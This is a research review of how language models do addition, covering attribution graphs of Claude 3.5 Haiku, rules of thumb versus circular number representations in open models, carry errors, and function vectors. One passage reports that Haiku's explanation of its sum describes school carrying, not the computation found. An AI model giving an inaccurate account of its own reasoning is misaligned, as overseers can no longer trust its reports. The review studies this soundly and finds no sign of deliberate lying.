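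The tens digits alone would give a less precise estimate, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The school method uses the carried 1 to choose between them. Haiku's rough path can do without a separate carry because it represents the numbers more precisely than their tens digits do. If "near 36" means 34 to 38 and "near 60" means 58 to 62, the sum is between 92 and 100, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

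The model can identify 95, which neither path identifies alone, by adding the two paths' scores. For example, if the last-digit path adds 4 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and the rough path adds 4 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, the logit of 95 rises by 8, while those of 85 and 92 rise by only 4. If nothing else differs, 95 is then about 55 times as likely as either of them.

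Haiku does part of this combination before the output. The graph contains features that draw on both paths and represent sums ending in 95. These features promote both 95 and 195, so the model still needs information about the sum's size to choose between them. According to Ameisen and colleagues, almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

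It might seem simpler for a feature to read both numbers and respond directly to sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single step can't do this. Their argument, which they call the parallelogram constraint, starts from the fact that a feature or neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. When attention has just copied information about the two numbers a and b to the "=" sign, each number contributes separately to that total:

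h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Here u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) is that of the second, and c is a constant. The functions u and v can be as complicated as we like. Now compare four sums:

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, as a detector for sums of 5 must be. Then both terms on the left are above the threshold, so their total is more than twice the threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them is also above the threshold. The feature is therefore also active for 1+3 or 2+4, whose answers are 4 and 6.

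On an operand plot, these four sums form the corners of a small square. The two correct ones are diagonally opposite, and the constraint means that the feature must also respond to at least one of the other two. For the same reason, a single step can't produce a feature that responds only within a broad diagonal band. If a feature responds to 10+80 and 80+10, it must also respond to 10+10 or 80+80. A single step could detect that a sum is at least 88, because that range has no upper limit, but not that it lies between 88 and 97.

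A grid of dots satisfies the constraint. If a lookup feature responds to 36+59 and 16+29, the constraint requires it to respond to 36+29 or 16+59, and it should respond to both because each has a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. Such a feature is also easy to build. If a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both conditions hold.

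A later feature can detect sums ending in 5 by reading these lookup features. Suppose "ends in 1 plus ends in 4" and "ends in 2 plus ends in 3" each send it a value of 1 when active, and its threshold is 0.5. It receives 1 for 1+4 and 2+3, but 0 for 1+3 and 2+4, so the two sides of the equation above are now 2 and 0. They can differ because the thresholds in the earlier layer made each input depend on both numbers at once, so h no longer splits into one part from a and another from b.

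The constraint may also explain why Haiku has the features for adding a number ending in 9. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the lookup feature responds to a 6 and a 9 in either order. A feature that relied only on information copied by attention and was active for both 36+59 and 59+36 would also have to be active for 36+36 or 59+59. An earlier step that detects a 9 in either number could prevent this, as long as two 9s don't count twice as much as one.

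The argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as the transcoder's features, since both add up their inputs before applying a threshold. It assumes that attention and the scaling of the residual stream work the same way for all four sums, which is only approximately true in a real model. It also shows only that some intermediate step is necessary, which could be a table of digit pairs. The evidence that Haiku uses such a table comes from the plots and from experiments on the model.

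### What happens when features are suppressed

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model and measuring the effect on later groups and on the answer. In the text, they describe setting each group to the negative of its usual value, but their plot of the results gives the strength as twice that.

Suppressing the last-digit feature on either number weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size on either number weakened the rough lookup features and the estimate of the sum, but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

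The changes in the answer are harder to interpret. They support the claim that the last digit can change while the tens digit stays the same, but they don't support a rule for which digit replaces it. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is what one would get by adding 9 to 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. The same substitution would give 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the 98.

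The 98 also suggests that the rough path involves more than an estimate of 92. If the answer were just the number ending in 8 closest to 92, it would be 88, which is 4 away, not 98, which is 6 away. Other information about size must have favoured the nineties. It may have come from a feature that Ameisen and colleagues found for numbers beginning with 9, though they don't report suppressing that feature in this experiment.

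Reversing the lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" made the model spread its predictions over a range of about 5, rather than settle on another last digit. This would be expected if the feature supplies the exact last digit and the rough path supplies the approximate sum. The range is narrower than the ten consecutive numbers within which the method can work, so the rough path seems to have some margin for error. Reversing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the predictions over a wider range, perhaps because the broad feature for sums near 92 was still active.

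These interventions all concern 36+59, while the operand plots show when each feature is active across 10,000 sums. One would have to repeat the interventions on other sums to know whether the features affect those answers in the same way. Negative activity is also outside a feature's normal range, so the exact answers may partly reflect the strength of the intervention.

### Connections that hold across sums

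An attribution graph for 36+59 can't show how the model would use the same features on 47+28. To get a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the part of the virtual weights between features that stays the same on every prompt. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, this part is

V(s→t) = (Σ d(s, ℓ)) · e(t)

where d(s, ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e(t) is the direction that t reads, and the sum covers the layers from s up to t. It leaves out attention, so it describes only how features affect each other at a single token position. This suits addition fairly well, since most of the work takes place at the "=" sign.

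These weights are hard to interpret for features in general. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, even if they are never active on the same text. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games has some of its strongest connections to features for electric cars and peptides. Such accidental connections, called interference, have no effect if the two features are never active together.

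One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)] × V(s→t)

a(s) and a(t) are the activities of the two features, and E is the average over a large body of text. This moves board games and card games to the top of the list for the game feature. However, the result depends heavily on which features happen to occur together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active at the same time, so an important connection looks negligible.

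For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used a simpler remedy, keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots. In Haiku, the feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 7+8 and 1+4 as well as 6+9. The feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds lookup features for 9 plus several other digits. The rough lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60" receives input from the feature for adding something near 57, which is active on this prompt, and from another for adding something near 62.

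The lookup feature for 6+9 also feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. The rough path presumably determines which of these becomes active, so for 16+19 it would be the one for sums ending in 35. The single-prompt graph shows only the connection to sums ending in 95, so it isn't enough to tell whether the model reuses this last-digit step in other sums or has a step specific to 36+59. The weights make reuse much more plausible. Lindsey and colleagues also found the same lookup feature active in journal citations and in tables of figures.

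Ameisen and colleagues charted the connections among all 2,931 features that are prominent on these sums in the 18-layer model. The diagram for 36+59 shows only a handful of feature groups, so the chart gives a better idea of how much the diagram leaves out. However, the chart describes the transcoder's weights, and nobody has tested each connection in the original model.

### How the model explains its answer

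Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary conversation, telling it to answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this longer prompt and found the same set of features as in the shorter one. They needed to check this because the model might have used one method for the bare sum and another in conversation.

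The explanation therefore doesn't describe the computation that Lindsey and colleagues found. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, most of which describe carrying, and separately learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, without any instructions about the steps. This is plausible, but they traced only the answer, so they have no direct evidence of where the explanation came from.

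The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the simplified graph has no feature for a carried 1 and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The absence of these steps is weaker evidence than the presence of the others, because Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of what the model does, even on short prompts. The model could carry a 1 in a part of the computation that the method misses, although the interventions show that the features in the graph have a large effect on the answer.

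The model's wrong explanation would be a lie only if the model represented how it had really added the numbers and then reported something else. The experiment provides no evidence of that. It also covers only one question about one sum, so it can't establish that a model never has access to its own computations.

The result may not hold for working written before an answer. Haiku gave 95 first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. If a model writes "6+9=15, carry the 1" before it answers, those words become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, and it may well use them.

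## Do open models add by rules of thumb or by rotating numbers on circles?

Only Anthropic can examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers elsewhere study addition in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They have developed two accounts that sound incompatible. In one, the model applies thousands of small rules of thumb, each of which makes some answers a little more likely. In the other, it represents numbers as angles on several circles and adds the angles. Some of the evidence for both accounts comes from the same models.

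### Where models add, and how small ones do it

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how information moves through several language models when they do arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token of the prompt, and the MLP layers there produce the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found the same structure in four models, but noted that the earlier work did not explain how the MLP layers turn two numbers into a sum.

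An explanation already existed for much smaller models. Also in 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which sums wrap round to 0 when they reach a fixed prime number p. If p is 7, 5+4 gives 2. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network saw only 30% of the possible pairs in training but eventually answered the other 70% perfectly, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

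The network had learned to represent each number as an angle. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. The network does this on a few circles at once, with the angle increasing at a different rate on each, and its output layer compares the result with the position of every candidate answer. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line.

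The last digit of a sum wraps round from 9 to 0, although the sum itself doesn't. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The numbers 36 and 59 are at the same angles as 6 and 9, because every extra ten adds a full turn. The circle therefore gives the last digit of 36+59 without any carrying.

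### Thousands of small rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226-68=", covering all four operations, and each number and answer fit in one token. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem.

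In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the MLP layers were enough for a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90, and the average over the four operations was 0.96. Three of the heads took part in every operation, and each copied from a single place, either the first number, the operator or the second number. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token, from about halfway through the network onward.

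They then patched single neurons in the later half and ranked them by their average effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. For each of these neurons, they plotted its activity against the two numbers, much as in an operand plot, and checked which answers it promotes. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. On 226-68, it slightly boosts 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons depend on only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

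From these plots, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a given remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number or the result has given digits in given places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
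| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | 68-68 |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counts as following a rule if the problems that activate it most strongly overlap enough with the problems that satisfy the rule. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers below 100 have answers ending in 5. A neuron counts as a detector for these problems if they make up at least 600 of the 1,000 problems that activate it most strongly. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation follow at least one rule.

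That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron has many chances to match a rule. The candidate rules include overlapping ranges of several lengths, eleven divisors and many digit patterns. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent labels to check the matches against, and they chose the 60% threshold after judging by eye how many matches were false.

The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The paper suggests that the drop was limited because several other rules also support each answer, and because some neurons miss problems that their rule should cover. In a further test, removing the neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose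 rules don't apply.

Llama 3 8B's mistakes don't seem to come from missing rules. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. There is also no sign that the rules replace an earlier method during training. At saved stages of Pythia-6.9B's training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero.

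Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table of answers. The ablations show that the neurons affect the models' answers, most strongly where their rules apply, but they don't show that the rules are unrelated. Ten neurons that each respond to a different last digit could be ten separate rules or ten positions on one circle.

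### Fast and slow waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied how models add by examining which answers each layer promotes. They further trained GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

For every attention and MLP layer, the researchers calculated how much the layer's output raises the score of each possible answer. A layer that raises the score of every even number produces a curve with a period of 2, while one that raises the scores of numbers near the answer produces a single broad hump. The Fourier transform splits any such curve into waves of different periods. In this model, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP layers also had strong slow waves,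 which indicate the answer's rough size.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones from the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing waves also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, it still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. Ameisen and colleagues' experiments on Haiku show a similar split between the answer's rough size and its last digit.

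Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out remainders. The table supports the claim about MLP layers better than the claim about attention layers. Removing fast waves from both kinds of layer does much more harm than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP layers must also carry some information about remainders. The experiment also tests what each layer writes, and an attention layer can write a remainder that an earlier MLP layer computed.

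The waves are already in the number embeddings, which are the vectors that number tokens start with. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random values, the waves didn't appear. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small, trained the same way, reached only 54%. With embeddings from a model that had already learned from ordinary text, it reached 100% in all five runs. Apparently those embeddings contained what the model needed to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

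Models probably don't have to learn from text to develop circular representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition can develop them too, depending on how they split numbers into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000, which wrap around as in Nanda and colleagues' task. If an answer takes one token, whether the representations develop depends on the training procedure.

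Zhou and colleagues also found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was always a multiple of 10. They see this as a hint that these closed models use the same waves. This evidence is weak because any method that handles the last digit separately from the sum's overall size, including a collection of rules of thumb, would make such errors.

### The number helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the strongest case that language models use the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

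In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers vary in two ways. One component increases steadily with the number, and others repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine these in one formula for the residual stream at a number a:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(a) has nine entries, one for position along a line and two for each circle, and the researchers fit the matrix C to the model's activity. With only one circle, the numbers would lie on a helix, winding round as they move along the line, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The evidence for the period of 2 was fragile at first, because it appeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 360 in GPT-J but not when they included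 361. Later tests supported it.

A good fit doesn't show that GPT-J uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. Suppose the prompt is 31+59. They would replace the activity at "31" with the vector that the formula gives for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at each method's best layer, the helix raised the correct logit by 7.21. Copying the model's real activity raised it by 8.34, so the helix preserves about 86% of the effect with nine numbers. The circles alone raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the formula doesn't succeed just because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

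GPT-J, which has 28 layers, does the rest of the computation in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a new helix vector for the sum, and later MLP layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. A few late attention heads also pass the sum on to the output. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, they could explain why Zhou and colleagues found remainders in attention.

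The gap in this account is the step from two helices to one. The model stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and to add two angles in that form it could use the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For the last digits of 36 and 59, A is 216 degrees and B is 324 degrees. The identity gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), which is −1 after rounding, the cosine of 180 degrees. The identity requires multiplying a property of one number by a property of the other, which an ordinary neuron can't do directly because it only adds up its inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use identities of this kind. They couldn't isolate the step, so they show the angles before and after the addition but not the rotation itself.

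Llama 3.1 8B is the best of the three models at addition, but the helix for the sum explains its activity least well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified methods, perhaps because its neurons are gated, meaning that each multiplies two values computed from its input. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than a generic nine-dimensional summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the model's representation of numbers must have further structure that the helix misses.

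One of their experiments suggests why a model would use circles when a line seems simpler. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors. The fit was almost perfect, but adding numbers by their positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The points for 94 and 95 are so close on a line from 0 to 100 that a small error confuses them, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2.

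Circles have a different weakness. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer c by how closely its angles match those of 95, and all four circles count equally:

score(c) = Σ cos(2π(95 − c)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10, 100

The right answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only about 1.1. But 85 and 105 score 3.8, because they match 95 exactly on three of the four circles. Errors of 10 should therefore be the most common, and in GPT-J they are. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion of the sum's helix into an answer. Missed carries don't seem to be responsible, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

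### One neuron, two descriptions

The two accounts are easier to reconcile at the level of a single neuron. Suppose a neuron reads the last-digit angle of the sum s and receives the input

cos(36° × (s − 5))

A neuron's input could be a smooth wave with a period of 10 that equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and less for every other digit. If the neuron's threshold is 0.9, its output would follow a rule: it would be active only for sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the outputs, so the two groups could have described this neuron differently and both been right.

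The same reasoning works for a neuron that comes earlier, before the model has the sum. Such a neuron can read only the separate angles of a and b:

cos(36° × (a − 6)) + cos(36° × (b − 9))

The total is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron is a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, like the one in Haiku. It could then write the vector for 180 degrees, the position of 5. One such neuron for each pair of last digits would turn any two angles into the angle for their sum without multiplication. The model would then represent numbers as the Clock algorithm does but use a table to carry out the rotation. This is only a possibility, because real neurons have softer thresholds and respond more broadly, but it would explain why the multiplication is so hard to locate.

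Kantamneni and Tegmark's results on neurons are consistent with both descriptions. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the sums, a proportion close to what Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a+b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The lost performance could be due to rules that don't repeat, or just to imperfect fits.

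*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests the waves in Llama 3.1 8B, where the evidence for them had been weakest. It mainly studies questions about months, weekdays and hours, but also includes plain sums of numbers up to 100. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two numbers. The researchers could replace either number in the model's activity before this MLP and change the answer to match. After the MLP, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could replace the sum.

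They trained probes to read the sum's angle on circles of many periods, and the probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To test whether the model uses these circles, they changed the activity after layer 18 so that the angles matched a different sum, and the model's predictions moved towards that sum. However, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and they concede that changing the circles alone may not fully override the later layers.

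Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for the questions about dates and times. The neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle of one period. A single neuron in the cluster for period 10 might well look like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules about last digits. But the neurons are organised by period and share a set of circles, whereas "bag" suggests a loose collection.

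### What would separate the accounts

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the computation the waves don't explain. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range of numbers, so the wave account is informative only if a few periods are sufficient. Some patterns need many periods. The numbers that start with 95, for example, include 95 and 950 to 959, which don't repeat at regular intervals. Haiku's feature for numbers beginning with 9 has the same problem. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron that matters for subtraction is active when the result is a multiple of 8, and 8 isn't one of the helix's periods.

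Neither group claims its account is complete. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several. One could test which account is closer to the truth by removing the neurons that follow irregular rules and comparing the damage with that from removing equally active neurons that follow periodic ones. If a model could still add almost perfectly without the irregular neurons, the Clock would explain nearly all of how it adds.

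The ablations by rule can't settle this, because a neuron that thresholds a wave also matters most for the sums that fit its rule. A better test would be to shift the last-digit angles by half a digit. For 36+59, this would put the period-10 angle at 198 degrees, midway between 5 and 6, with matching shifts on the period-2 and period-5 circles. If the later layers respond continuously to the angle, the model should split its prediction about evenly between 95 and 96. If they use separate rules with sharp thresholds, both rules might fail to apply, leaving the last digit uncertain.

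The strongest evidence for the Clock would be a demonstration from the weights that the neurons in one cluster together perform the rotation, turning any pair of input angles into their sum, including pairs not used to identify the neurons.

### Why long sums go wrong

All of these experiments use short sums whose answers take one token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers, on 10,000 problems. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has a separate token for each digit. Like Gemma 2 on 36+59, the model has to predict each carry before it writes the digits to the right.

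They describe the carry with a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so for the hundreds digit Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

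Wen and colleagues examined the final layer's activity just before the model wrote the fifth digit. On a two-dimensional map, the activity formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster was split according to the carry. States with the same column total but different carries formed a path from one cluster to the next, along which the activity changed gradually with Φ. Most wrong answers lay between two clusters, where the column total was right but the carry was ambiguous.

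To explain the errors, they propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The best fit to the model's errors gave a σ of about 0.05. At 1.51, Φ is roughly ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so an error is almost impossible. At 1.95, the chance is about 16%. The actual error rates did peak near whole numbers, and the formula accounted for 80% of their variation. With five numbers to add, σ rose to about 0.25, and even a Φ of 1.51 would then lead to an error about 5% of the time.

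Wen and colleagues fitted the noise value to the errors rather than measuring it in the model. But two of their experiments support the idea that carries are the weak point. In the first, they pushed the activity along the path between two clusters, and answers near a boundary changed after a smaller push than answers well inside a cluster, although they report the thresholds for only four examples. In the second, they used probes to read the column total and the carry, and recalculated the digit whenever the model's output was inconsistent with them. This raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 89.6%. Accuracy reached 96.0% when they used the true carry in place of the probe's estimate, but only 90.5% when they used the true column total instead.

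This picture resembles Haiku's combination of an exact last digit and a rough size. But it doesn't explain GPT-J's errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the sum involved a carry. The difference may come from how the models tokenize numbers. GPT-J produces a short answer as a single token, while Qwen3-4B has to work out each carry separately.

Wen and colleagues also see a conflict between their results and the Clock. On a clock with ten positions, 9 and 0 are neighbours, so an error that turns a 9 into a 0 should be as likely as one that turns a 4 into a 5. In Qwen3-4B's final layer, the clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart, with no continuous path between them. But the final layer mainly determines the next token, and a model could add on circles in its middle layers before converting the result into separate tokens. Feucht and colleagues found circles for the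 sum in layer 18 of a 32-layer model. Measuring the distance between 9 and 0 at the corresponding depth in Qwen3-4B would be a fairer test of the Clock.

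## How does a model infer from examples that it should add a fixed number?

The prompt "36+59=" contains both numbers to be added, but other prompts leave one out. A capable model continues "5→8, 1→4, 2→" with 5, although the 3 it must add appears nowhere in the prompt. It must infer this offset from the examples and then add it to 2. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same.

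### Function vectors

In 2023, Hendel et al. and Todd et al. separately found that models condense such examples into a vector, which Todd et al. called a function vector. To get the function vector for naming capitals, researchers run the model on many prompts such as "France→Paris, Australia→" and average the output of a few attention heads at the last token. Adding this vector to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, such as "Japan→", makes the model answer "Tokyo".

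This shows that the heads carry the task, but not how the vector encodes it. Naming capitals is also a poor test case, because "Japan→" alone hints at "Tokyo". Hu, Yin and colleagues therefore studied addition in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025). A bare "2→" gives no hint of the number to add, and their 30 tasks, adding 1 through 30, differ only in that number. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. After five examples, it answered 87% of the prompts correctly.

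### From 1,024 heads to three

Hu and colleagues built a function vector for each offset k from all 1,024 attention heads, with an adjustable weight for each head:

v(k) = Σ c(h) · h(k)

Here h(k) is the average output of head h over 100 prompts with offset k, and its weight c(h) lies between 0 and 1. They added v(k) to prompts without examples, a third of the way through the network, and adjusted the weights to minimise

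average loss on the answer x + k + 0.05 · Σ c(h)

The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The second term works like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder and pushes the weights of unhelpful heads to zero. After training on 25 of the 30 offsets, 33 heads had weights above 0.2, and the rest were below 0.01. On the five offsets left out of training, the vector gave 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for real examples, so the weights generalized beyond the training offsets.

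Todd and colleagues had ranked heads by their individual effect. The top 33 heads by that ranking gave only 31% accuracy, while the optimised set gave 85% even without the weights. The two sets shared 13 heads. A joint search can find heads that work well together, which a ranking of single heads can miss.

Some of the 33 heads might only signal that the answer should be a number. To separate these from the heads that carry the offset k, the researchers replaced a head's output for one offset with its average over all 30 offsets, which removes information about k and keeps the rest. They could do this to 30 of the 33 heads with little loss. The remaining three heads are two in layer 15 and one in layer 13.

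| Prompt | Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | none | 87% |
| Five examples | offset information removed from the three heads | 43% |
| No examples | output of all 33 heads added | 85% |
| No examples | same, with offset information from only the three heads | 79% |

Removing the offset information from three other heads made almost no difference, with accuracy staying at 86% or higher in 19 of 20 random choices of heads. Without the three main heads, accuracy was still 43%, far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 30 offsets. Other parts of the model must therefore also carry the offset, or be able to supply it when those heads don't.

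The three heads also partly duplicate one another. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the output of a single head by five or six, the two heads in layer 15 gave 85% and 83% accuracy on their own, and the one in layer 13 gave 66%. No other head in those layers exceeded 19%, whatever the multiplier.

### Six dimensions for thirty offsets

Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six directions accounted for 97% of its variation across the 30 offsets. Discarding the other directions reduced the three heads' accuracy from 79% to 76%.

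Hu and colleagues found that they could combine these six directions into waves that rise and fall with k, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four fast waves all repeat after ten steps, so they can encode the last digit of k but can't distinguish 3 from 13 or 23. The two slow waves can distinguish these offsets, which are at about 22, 94 and 166 degrees on a circle with a period of 50. The model thus splits an offset that isn't stated in the prompt into a last digit and a rough size, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku splits a sum.

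With only 30 offsets, a search over many possible waves could find a good fit by luck, so the interventions are better evidence than the fit. When the researchers kept only the four fast dimensions of the strongest head, its answers were often wrong but usually had the right last digit. When they removed those four dimensions, almost all the wrong answers had the wrong last digit.

The evidence for the direction with a period of 2 is weaker. Removing it hardly increased errors, even errors about whether the answer was odd or even. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because guessing odd or even is right half the time. Redundancy seems at least as likely an explanation, since the two waves with a period of 10 can already determine the last digit.

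This compact mechanism also appears in smaller Llama models. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads in layer 14 gave 70% accuracy, higher than the 64% the model achieved with real examples. An average over 100 prompts probably gives a cleaner estimate of the offset than five examples do.

Qwen2.5-7B matches the account less well. It answered 91% of the prompts correctly with examples, but only 61% with the best function vector and 29% with the best three heads. One of those heads had the same periodic pattern. The output of the other two changed abruptly when the offset passed 10 and again when it passed 20. The researchers suspect that this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits.

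### What each example contributes

A head's output at the last token is a weighted sum over the positions in the prompt:

h = Σ α(t) · O V z(t)

α(t) is the attention that the head gives to position t, z(t) is the residual stream there, and the matrices V and O turn it into what the head writes. Hu and colleagues could therefore examine each token's contribution separately and compare it with the vectors for the 30 offsets.

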